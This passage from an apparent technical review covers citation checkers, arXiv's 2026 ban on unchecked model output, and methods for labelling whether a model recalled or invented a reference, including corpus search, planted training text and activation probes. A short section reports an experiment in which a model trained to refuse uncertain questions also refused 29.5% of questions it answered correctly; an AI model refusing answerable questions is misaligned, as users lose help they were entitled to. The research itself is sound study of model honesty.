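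A developer building a support check has to decide how much of the source the model reads. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge citations from papers written by people. It accepted 16% to 17% of the correct citations when given only abstracts, and 36% to 38% when given the full text. Every citation it accepted was correct, but an editor using this check would get many false alarms. GPT-4o could reject a good citation because of small differences in terminology between the claim and the source.

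CiteGuard takes a passage with the citation removed and searches for a paper that fits. It can request the surrounding sentences and search inside papers, so it can find evidence that isn't in the abstract. Choi and colleagues tested it on CiteME, a set of 130 computer-science passages with one missing citation each. Using GPT-4o, CiteGuard found the original paper 45.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for an earlier system called CiteAgent. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it reached 68.1%, close to the human score of 69.2%. It did much worse on a small set of biomedical passages, where it found 28.3% of the original papers using another model, Kimi-K2.

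Several papers can support the same sentence, so these scores understate how often CiteGuard finds a suitable source. Counting alternatives that expert annotators approved raised agreement for the DeepSeek-R1 version to 71.6%. For the same reason, a manuscript's citation may still be sound when CiteGuard suggests a different paper. This limits CiteGuard as a support check, since it predicts what a researcher would cite, which is only related to whether a source supports the claim.

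Other tools directly test whether a source supports a claim. Tay describes SemanticCite, which uses the source's full text to classify each claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain.

### How well complete checkers perform

Shi and colleagues built a test set of 6,475 real and 2,967 fake citations. Of these, 2,889 real and 467 fake ones came from manuscripts and other scholarly records. For the rest, the team took verified references and altered some, for example by paraphrasing a title, adding an author, or changing the venue, year or DOI. The fake citations therefore include citations of real papers with a wrong detail.

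Their checker has five parts. The first extracts the reference's fields, the second looks for a previously verified match, and the third searches the web. If the reference is still unresolved, the fourth runs a slower search of Google Scholar and publishers' pages. The fifth, a judge model, compares the fields with the evidence.

| Checker | Altered set: fakes caught | Altered set: real references flagged | Manuscript set: fakes caught | Manuscript set: real references flagged |
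|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CiteAudit** | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| **GPTZero** | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

*Results calculated from the counts in Shi and colleagues. GPTZero is a commercial checking service.*

CiteAudit has the best overall balance on both sets, although its developers also built the test. They argue that the altered references represent natural errors well, partly because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in each set. The false alarms don't support this, since GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the altered set but almost half of those from manuscripts. One likely reason is that the altered set's real references came from clean database entries, while references in manuscripts are messier.

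The general-purpose models in the table now have successors, which may do better. Shi and colleagues also found that such models didn't reliably search even when told to, and that users couldn't see the evidence behind a verdict.

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, after checking every reference by hand. They classed 33 as problematic, a category that includes wrong details as well as invented works.

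| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| **RefChecker** | 32 | 36 |
| **CheckIfExist** | 31 | 34 |
| **Hallucinator** | 29 | 28 |
| **HalRef** | 24 | 53 |
| **HalluCiteChecker** | 18 | 20 |

Badalova and Mayr conclude that the tools are useful for a first screening but not for a final decision. They mainly criticize the tools for misreading references in PDFs, searching too few databases, depending on incomplete records and giving inconsistent results. Some tools are also sensitive to formatting or hard to set up. Badalova and Mayr call for checkers that search several sources and show how they reached a verdict. The sample is too small to rank the tools with confidence, especially since 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. Still, every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references.

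Many commercial services give even less detail. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) lists four that return only "real" or "fake" without naming the field that caused the problem, so an editor can't tell whether to look for a missing paper or a mistyped year.

### Most flagged references are real

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. CiteAudit's results on references from manuscripts provide an example. It caught 444 of 467 fakes, a sensitivity of 95.1%, and flagged 149 of 2,889 real references, a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. For the share of fakes, take the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv in 2025. Among 100,000 references, 390 would then be fake and 99,610 real:

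- fakes flagged: 390 × 444/467 ≈ 371
- real references flagged: 99,610 × 149/2,889 ≈ 5,137

Of the 5,508 references the checker flags, 5,137 (93%) are real. In the test itself, only about 25% of flagged references were real, because fakes made up 14% of the set.

The share of flagged references that are real depends heavily on both the tool and the archive. At SSRN's estimated rate of 1.91% fake references, 74% of the references that CiteAudit flags would be real. With RefChecker's false-alarm rate and arXiv's share of fakes, more than 99% of flagged references would be real. For half of CiteAudit's flags on arXiv to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.37%, a fourteenth of the measured rate.

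The calculation mixes two definitions, since Zhao and colleagues counted only nonexistent works, while CiteAudit also checks for wrong details. Some of the additional flags would therefore be real mistakes in references to existing papers.

False alarms also add up within a paper. If each of 50 real references has an independent 5.2% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one gets flagged is over 90%. A journal that rejected every paper with a flagged reference would reject nearly all papers with 50 real references.

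### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. His examples include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments. arXiv bans the authors for a year, and after that they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted.

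According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv uses a detection algorithm to identify suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about papers already online. Dietterich told *Nature* that moderators will also consider appeals. Automated screening can direct attention to a paper, but given the error rates above, a flag from a reference checker is far from incontrovertible evidence. Someone would still need to search for the work and rule out an unindexed source, a changed title or a faulty record. The policy is also better suited to catching invented works than unsupported claims, because it is much harder to prove that an author never checked what a real paper says.

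arXiv holds authors responsible for everything they submit, regardless of how a false reference arose. A developer who wants a model to report truthfully whether it remembered a source does need to know how the reference arose, but no check of the finished reference can settle that. A correct guess passes just as a recalled reference does, and the same error can have different causes. The shortened title "Unseen" in Tay's test came from a search tool's export, but a model that half-remembered the paper could have written the same thing.

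## Labelling whether a citation was recalled or inferred

A developer needs citations of known origin to train a model to report where its citations came from, or to test those reports. Retrieved citations are easy to label, because the developer can save the model's context and search it. Telling a recalled citation from an inferred one is much harder. A citation is recalled only if the reference was in the model's training data and caused the model to produce the citation. Most labelling methods test one of these conditions and assume the other.

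### Searching the training corpus

The most direct method is to look for the reference in the training data. Most developers keep their training data private, so this works only for open models such as the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of its training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. An index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

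The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus. It keeps the most distinctive ones, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds.

This tool can match a reference only in pieces, because a matching passage can't continue past a full stop and a reference has full stops after initials, the year and the title. The invented RFM paper that Niimi examined would probably produce matches too, since its surnames and journal are real. A developer therefore has to check that one document contains all the pieces close together.

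Exact matching also misses text that appears in a different form. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. References also vary in form, because each journal has its own style for names, titles and page numbers.

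Counting occurrences has the same problem. Zhong and colleagues searched two open corpora for the titles and first authors of 6,048 papers. For most groups of papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, the average count was close to zero, and small changes to the query greatly changed the counts. They concluded that such counts don't reliably measure how common a paper is in training data. A count of zero may mean only that the corpus contains the reference in another format.

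For closed models, researchers often use a paper's citation count instead. This works better for averages than for labelling single references. In Niimi's sample, citation count explained 56% of the variation in how accurately GPT-4.1 reproduced real references. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, but the model's training data ended in June 2024, so some counts included citations made after that date. Smith and colleagues could not confidently match about 10% of correctly recalled references to a database record with a citation count. The unmatched papers were disproportionately obscure, and obscure papers are the hardest to label.

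### Planting text in the training data

Even a perfect search would show only that a reference was in the training data, not that the model retained it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the difference between exposure and retention by planting book passages, biographies and test questions in training data. They removed documents that already matched these texts, then randomly assigned each text between 0 and 256 copies. They also trained otherwise identical models without the planted texts.

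The finished model had not memorized texts planted only in the first quarter of training. It memorized texts planted in the last quarter better than texts spread throughout. With the same number of copies, a model with 8 billion weights memorized the texts less well after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. Twenty copies of a reference could therefore be enough for one model to memorize it but not another.

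What a model recalls also depends on the prompt. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on it could almost always fill in a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name, which is closer to what happens when a user asks for a source.

A developer could use this design to label citations by planting references to invented works in the training data, recording which works were included and how often. Asking the model about invented works left out of the data would measure how often it guesses correctly. This control is necessary because some details are predictable. For example, Wei and colleagues chose names to fit each person's nationality, so a model could guess the nationality from the name without having seen the biography.

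The method assumes that the model learns planted references as it learns real ones. People cite a real paper in many styles and discuss it in their own words, so planted references should vary in format and context rather than being identical copies. In *Hubble*, training on paraphrased biographies made the larger model better at answering from a name alone, at least when there were many copies. The labels apply only to the model trained on the planted references, so this method can't label the citations of a finished commercial assistant.

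### Training with and without a document

Comparing models trained with and without a text tests directly whether an output depends on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a document's memorization score as a difference:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x when trained with x − average accuracy on x when trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. Training a new pair of models for every document would take far too much computation, so the researchers trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document in a dataset.

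An unusual news report in capital letters scored 0.65. A formulaic article about stock options scored only 0.04, because models that weren't trained on it were trained on others almost identical to it. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more of them tended to score lower (r = −0.39).

Memorization scores are a problem for famous papers. Thousands of documents contain the reference for the Vision Transformer, so removing one from the training data would hardly affect the model. Each document's score would be near zero, even though the model clearly recalls the reference. To label a citation this way, a developer would have to remove every document that contains it.

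Removing every trace of a text is difficult, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted all exact copies from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When they also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model could still complete about 1%.

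Every surviving passage checked by hand had near-duplicates in the original training data. Under the stricter filter, more of the surviving passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can therefore produce a correct output from a slightly different copy or a general pattern, even if the exact text was never in its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-copy test with 1,000 passages and a small OLMo model. Many of the passages that model memorized were software licences and other boilerplate, so the rates may not apply to references.

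Another approach takes less compute because it estimates each document's effect without retraining the model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for an 8-billion-weight model by calculating how each training passage would change the weights. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but their method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer. Many of these influential passages didn't state the fact and instead strengthened general associations with a name or a type of fact. The two kinds of passage overlapped more in larger models. Training passages can also influence an inferred citation, so finding influential passages doesn't show that the model recalled the reference.

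Even a perfect comparison can leave the origin of a single output uncertain. Suppose models produce a reference correctly 70% of the time when trained with it and 20% of the time when trained without it. If seeing the reference never makes a model less accurate, 50 of every 70 correct outputs (71%) depend on having seen it. The other 20 would have been correct anyway, and nothing in the outputs shows which they are.

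### Sampling the model repeatedly

Repeated sampling needs no access to the training data. A developer asks the model for the same reference several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares the answers. This assumes that a recalled reference will stay the same while an invented one will change.

But models can also guess consistently. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that an older model, GPT-2 XL, had completed correctly and that earlier research had treated as recalled. They judged that the model had probably relied on shortcuts for 510 of them, such as guessing a person's country from their name, and that 365 were too obscure for it to have memorized.

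Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five differently worded prompts. GPT-2 XL passed this test in 8,352 cases involving made-up subjects, which it could not have remembered. They therefore labelled an answer as exact recall only if it was also correct, had no obvious shortcut, and concerned a subject with enough Wikipedia page views.

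A model is less likely to guess the same full reference repeatedly than the same country, but it may guess a short, generic title just as consistently. Low agreement can also mislead, because a model that can recall ten suitable papers may name a different one each time. One solution is to give the model the topic and first author, sample only the remaining fields, and compare each field separately.

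### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Researchers who study memorization have tried to sort it into types, which might help with labelling. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied the Pythia models, whose training data is public. They counted a sequence as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens from its training data, produced the next 32 exactly. They then applied these rules in order:

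1. If the sequence has more than five duplicates in the training data, it is **recitation**. Examples include Bible verses and software licences.
2. If it follows a repeating or counting pattern, it is **reconstruction**. One example is a list of numbers from 181 to 202.
3. Anything else is **recollection**, meaning that the model reproduced a rare sequence with no obvious pattern.

They set the threshold for recitation at six duplicates because perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, best separated memorized from unmemorized sequences at that count. It separated them less well for more common sequences.

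| Type | Smallest model (70 million weights) | Largest model (12 billion weights) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recitation** | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| **Reconstruction** | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| **Recollection** | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

*Memorized sequences of each type, from the counts in Prashanth and colleagues.*

Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorized sequences in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. Prashanth and colleagues give the figure for the largest model as 11.3%, but that doesn't match their own counts. They also report a jump in reconstruction late in the largest model's training, which appears in their percentages but not in their counts.

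The types also differed in what made memorization more likely. Additional duplicates raised the chance of memorization for sequences that had five or fewer, but made little difference beyond that. Rare tokens made recollection less likely, which could matter for references with unusual surnames. A statistical model that treated the three types separately predicted memorization better overall than one that treated them alike, although it was imprecise for recollection.

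The recollection examples give some reason for doubt, because many are legal or religious texts, which usually exist in several slightly different versions. The model may have seen a passage many times in other wordings, even if the exact wording was rare.

### Guess or recall?

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether these types correspond to different processes inside the model. They used attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the text. The weights for a 64-token sequence form grids that resemble images, so the researchers trained small image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's type from its grids. They reasoned that this should be easy if the types involve different processes.

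They scored each set of categories by its worst-recognized category, using the F1 score, which combines how many members of a category the networks found with how often that label was right. With unmemorized text as a fourth category, Prashanth's types scored 64.7%. Recollection was the weakest. Of the 54 sets that Dentan and colleagues tested, the best had three categories and scored 89.0%:

- **Guess:** memorized text that is largely predictable from the prompt, with roughly half or more of the continuation constrained by what came before.
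- **Recall:** all other memorized text, however many duplicates it has.
- **Non-memorized:** text that the model doesn't reproduce exactly.

Three categories are easier to tell apart than four, but this explains only part of the improvement. On a scale where random guessing scores 0% and perfect classification scores 100%, the best three-category set scored 83.6% and the best four-category set scored 63.7%. Most of the gain comes from merging recitation and recollection. A set that merged them but kept the original definition of reconstruction scored 87.7%, almost as high as the final version.

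Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorizing a text after only a few exposures is not a distinct process and may be an illusion. Attention in the lower layers was most useful for identifying guesses, often because it linked repeated phrases, while the final layers were most useful for identifying recall, where each token drew on the few just before it. The study is good evidence against a separate recollection category in the Pythia models, but it tested no other models and left out the feed-forward layers, which also store information.

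Neither set of categories can label citations directly. Both studies start with text from the training data, so the memorized categories never include an invented citation. Their prompts also supply 32 tokens of the original, which would be most of a 40-token reference. The idea of a guess is still useful, because a model can often predict much of a title from the words in the user's request.

### Labelling five citations

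For each citation, a developer with an open model and its training data can count the documents that contain both the title and the first author. The developer can then give the model the topic and first author ten times, worded differently each time, and count how often it repeats the original title.

The developer labels a citation as recalled if at least 20 documents contain it and at least eight samples agree, and as inferred if no documents contain it and at most three samples agree. Any other citation is labelled unresolved. These thresholds are only for illustration.

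| Citation | Documents | Agreeing samples | Does the work exist? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A landmark paper | 3,000 | 10 of 10 | Yes | Recalled |
| **B.** An invented paper with a plausible title | 0 | 0 of 10 | No | Inferred |
| **C.** A real paper published after the training data ended | 0 | 1 of 10 | Yes | Inferred |
| **D.** An invented paper copied into many reference lists | 40 | 9 of 10 | No | Recalled |
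| **E.** A real review whose title closely follows the request | 0 | 9 of 10 | Yes | Unresolved |

The label does not depend on whether the work exists. Citation C is labelled inferred because it was a guess that happened to be right, and citation D is labelled recalled because the model accurately remembered a false reference.

Citation E meets only one of the two criteria. The search may have missed the reference, or the model may be making the same guess each time. The developer should search again, first for the title alone, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and then for other forms of the author's name. If these searches find 30 documents with the reference, the citation meets both criteria and the developer can label it recalled.

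If the second search finds nothing, the developer can test whether the title is predictable. Suppose the request was for a systematic review of sleep apps for teenagers, and the title is "Sleep apps for teenagers: a systematic review". The developer could ask the model for systematic reviews on topics that have none. If the model keeps producing titles of the same form, citation E is probably inferred.

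If the result is still unclear, the developer should leave citation E out of the training examples, since a wrong label would teach the model to misreport whether it recalled or inferred a citation. In a test, the developer should report unresolved citations separately, because dropping them would remove the hardest cases and make the model look more reliable than it is.

The same applies when many documents contain a reference but few samples agree. The model may have forgotten the reference, or may recall it only with a more specific prompt. Planted references can help the developer choose better thresholds by showing how often the model gives consistent answers about works it has never seen.

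## Reading the model's internal states for signs of recall

Besides searching the training data or sampling a model repeatedly, a developer who has the weights can record the model's activations, or hidden states, which are the numbers it computes for each token as it writes. If these numbers differ between recalled and invented citations, the developer could use them to label citations without the training data, and could perhaps train the model to report the difference.

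### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers and passes it to the next layer. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists, or an average over several tokens, and estimates a property such as whether the model invented the citation. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum:

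P(invented) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, σ is the logistic function, and the weights w and the constant b belong to the probe. To train the probe, a developer collects citations the model has written, labels each one, and saves the activations at the citation's tokens. A program then adjusts w and b until the probe's estimates fit the labels. The language model's own weights stay the same.

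The developer then tests the probe on citations that were not used to train it. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random invented citation above a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The test citations must come from different questions than the training citations. Suppose a developer asks a model about the same nonexistent paper with four different prompts, and the model invents a citation each time. If three of the answers go into the training set and the fourth into the test set, the probe can classify the fourth correctly just by recognizing the topic. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights and only a few thousand training examples easily learns such shortcuts. Putting every answer to a question on the same side of the split prevents this one. The developer also needs controls for other shortcuts, such as using a question's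 difficulty to predict whether the citation is invented, which can work if the model tends to invent citations on harder questions.

### A probe trained on invented citations

Naboulsi first tested whether a general truth probe would also work on citations. The probe was trained on activations from Tülu 3 8B, one of the models in the fabrication study, for 4,026 true and false statements. At layer 14, which Naboulsi chose because it worked best on held-out statements, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.947. On 4,587 citations written by the model, about half of them invented, its AUROC was 0.434.

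Chance explains the probe's score below 0.5 as well as a backwards ranking of the citations does. Naboulsi trained twenty more probes on shuffled labels, and they scored between 0.398 and 0.625 on the citations. Choosing another layer didn't help, since the best score at any layer was 0.528. Naboulsi interprets the result as the probe failing to transfer from one task to another, which leaves open whether the activations carry some other signal that a citation is invented.

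The model's internal states do seem to differ between real and invented citations. A probe trained on 2,294 of the citations scored 0.886 on the other 2,293, which came from different questions. This means that, given one real and one invented citation, the probe would rank them correctly nearly nine times in ten.

Naboulsi then checked whether this probe was only detecting difficult questions. Naboulsi measured difficulty by how often the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, cited anything in its four answers to a question. A probe trained to predict this measure scored just 0.522 at separating invented citations from real ones. On questions about obscure and nonexistent works alone, the citation probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe 0.530.

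This control rules out less than a reader might infer from the numbers. Four answers can distinguish only five levels of difficulty, and how readily a base model cites something is a poor measure of how hard a particular reference is to recall. For questions about real works, the work's citation count would be a more direct measure, because Niimi found that it closely tracks accuracy.

The experiment also covers only one small model. Naboulsi had planned to use a 70-billion-weight model, but the study had no money left and the available graphics card was too small. Even the 8-billion-weight model had to be quantized, with its weights rounded to four bits, so its activations differ somewhat from those behind the original answers. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Naboulsi claims only that a linear probe can decode a signal correlated with fabrication, and explicitly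 does not claim that the model knows a citation is fake.

The labels are a bigger problem for a developer interested in origin, because Naboulsi labelled citations by whether the work exists. In the worked example of five citations, the model guessed citation C, which happened to be real, and accurately remembered citation D, which was false. Naboulsi's labels would put C with the real citations and D with the invented ones, the reverse of what a recall probe needs. A developer could use more citations like these to test what the probe detects. If it detects recall, it should group D with the landmark paper and C with the inventions.

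Naboulsi's checking procedure also mislabeled some real citations as fabricated. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn which real papers the procedure tends to miss.

### Separate signals for authors, titles and years

A reference can be right in one field and wrong in another, and a single label for the whole citation doesn't show this. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for the author, title, venue, year and DOI fields. They used references that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had written on 50 computer-science topics, and kept all references on the same topic on one side of the data split.

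Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, so a probe that detects wrong authors is almost useless for detecting wrong titles. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field differently, which fits Niimi's finding that some fields become reliable long before others. A simpler possible explanation is that titles consist of words and years of digits, so weights fitted to one kind of token may not suit another, even if the errors have a common cause.

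It is also unclear how much these probes depend on recall. Chen and colleagues fed each finished reference back into the model, with tags around every field, and recorded the activations as the model read it. The probes therefore measure the model's response to a reference instead of the process that produced it. Much of the signal is already present in very early layers. The author probe's score ranged from a low of 0.892 at layer 8 to a high of 0.935 at layer 46, and the year probe did best at layer 2 of 64. At such early layers, the model has had little opportunity to combine information from different parts of the text, so some of the signal may come from the wording itself, such as surnames that often appear in the model's faulty references.

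Part of the signal affects what the model writes. For each field, Chen and colleagues identified a small set of neurons whose activity was linked to errors. Amplifying these neurons made the model hallucinate more, and suppressing them improved its accuracy. Suppressing random neurons did not improve accuracy.

### Errors that look like recall

A model can get a fact wrong because it has learned almost nothing about the subject, or because it has learned a strong association that doesn't answer the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago will correctly complete a sentence about the city where he studied, but the same association may lead it to wrongly name Chicago as his birthplace. If the model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston,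 it has no such association to draw on.

Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 sentences of this kind to both LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. When a model gave a wrong answer, they blocked its attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because the model had relied heavily on what it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. For LLaMA, 1,406 of 8,787 errors (16%) were associated.

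They then tested how well several signals could separate each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | LLaMA: unassociated errors | LLaMA: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe on the last token** | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| **Probe on the subject's name** | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| **Probe on attention to the subject** | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
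| **Probability of the answer** | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| **Popularity of the subject** | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

*AUROC for separating errors from correct answers (Cheang and colleagues).*

Every signal works fairly well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. This is partly true by definition, since an associated error is one that relies on the subject as a correct answer does. But the labelling used only attention, and Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance to correct answers when they disrupted the activations at the subject's name and at the last token.

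They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states at all. The later wording fits the results better, because scores of 0.69 and 0.63 are poor but above chance.

Associated errors are more common for better-known subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For those with the most, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. The associated share of all errors therefore rises from about 1% to 29%.

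Training a model to refuse has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the new questions it had answered correctly, so it could not distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

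These experiments used short factual answers, but they point to a specific weakness in any probe for invented citations. GPT-4.1, for example, merged two of Ian Goodfellow's papers and attributed to him a review he never wrote. The author, the topic and most of the title's words occur together throughout the training data, so the activations would probably resemble those of a correct reference. The probe would tend to pass the citation, and a model trained to report the probe's result would claim to remember the review. It would actually be recalling the link between an author and a subject rather than a reference.

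A good overall score can hide this weakness. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.93 against unassociated inventions and 0.69 against associated ones, and one invention in six is associated. Its overall AUROC is then 5/6 × 0.93 + 1/6 × 0.69 = 0.89, about the same as that of Naboulsi's probe. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately. For citations, that would mean testing separately on fake papers credited to well-known authors in their own fields.

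### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Researchers have traced a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that can produce such errors. They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept. In a conversation, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and pushes the model to decline. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group, so the model answers "basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin, so the "can't answer" features stay active and it declines to name his sport. When the researchers activated the features for known answers in the Batkin case, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

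The same researchers asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. Some of the features for known entities were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline there too. The model probably recognized Karpathy's name, which switched off the default refusal even though it could not recall one of his papers.

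This account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get clear effects. Activating the features for unknown names was also not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) describes directions in a model's activations that indicate whether the model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Pushing the activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't. This is separate evidence that a model can have an internal familiarity signal that influences whether it answers. But when a user asks for a citation, the signal may indicate whether the model recognizes the author or topic the user named, not whether it knows the reference it is about to write.

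### Telling context from memory

Probes have been more successful at telling whether an answer came from a document in the context or from the model's weights, which is a different part of the labelling problem. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) introduces AttriWiki, a dataset in which only one of the two sources is available for each answer.

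The researchers started with Wikipedia passages and picked out names of people, places and other entities. For each name, they asked the model three differently worded questions without showing it the passage. If the model gave the name even once, they counted it as known and removed it from the passage. They then had the model complete a sentence that called for the name, so it had to rely on memory. If the model never gave the name, they left it in the passage, so the model had to copy it. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. No article contributed examples to both the training and test sets.

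The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, averaged over the two categories, using activations from the end of the name. At the first token of the answer, before the model had written the full name, scores were still above 0.9. Classifiers given only the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so wording gives some clues but far too few to explain the probes' scores. Without further training, the probes were also 92% to 99% accurate on two existing sets of questions.

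By design, every memory example involves a name familiar to the model and every context example an unfamiliar one, so a probe could succeed by detecting familiarity. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions that the model could answer from memory but whose answers also appeared in the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the context, which it would not have done if it only detected whether the model could recall the fact. When they paired facts the model could recall with irrelevant passages, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting the presence of a passage.

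In a harder test, the right answer appeared in a passage about something else. Scores fell to 0.724 for the linear probe and to 0.541, close to guessing, for a more complex probe, a small neural network. The extra complexity had apparently let the network rely on whether the answer's words appeared in the passage.

Such a probe could help distinguish a retrieved citation from one the model produced from its weights. It can't separate recalled citations from inferred ones, because both come from the weights. A developer would need another probe for that, and the evidence for one is much weaker. Brink and colleagues also worked with single names, and note that their method struggles when an answer has no clear name to examine. A reference has several fields, and a model could copy the title from a search result and supply the year from memory.

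### Answers a model holds but doesn't give

A model that gives a wrong answer may still contain the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) put 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They examined cases where the model failed to rank the first token of the right answer above other tokens.

Researchers tried to read the right token from the model's middle layers. One method, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. They counted the token as readable only if it outscored all of up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about a birthplace. The right token was readable in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model. A trained probe identified it in 27% to 31%. A control probe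 trained on random labels identified it in only 10% to 15%, roughly the rate expected from choosing randomly among nine candidates.

Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. When they copied activations at a late layer from the successful version into the failing one, the correct first token became the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Activations copied from a different question did so in at most 12%. So when several prompts for the same reference produce different answers, the model may still hold the right one.

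Getting the first token right usually isn't enough to get the full answer right. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the internal support for the right token to a level typical of correct answers, the model chose that token in 83% to 92% of the cases it had failed, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. The method also requires knowing the right answer beforehand, so it can't be used to correct citations.

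Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating an answer read from a model's internal states as something the model believes. Their three reading methods, including an adjusted logit lens, each found the right token in only 10% to 16% of failures. Developers also need to distinguish what a model has stored from what it writes. A model may invent an author while carrying a trace of the real author's name. A probe that detects this trace shows that the model has stored something about the paper, but the citation is still invented.

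## Asking the model whether it remembers a source

A probe needs access to a model's activations, which most commercial developers keep private. People without that access have to ask the model instead. Its answer could show whether it knows the cited work or how it produced the citation, but researchers have much better evidence for the first use than for the second.

### Direct and indirect questions

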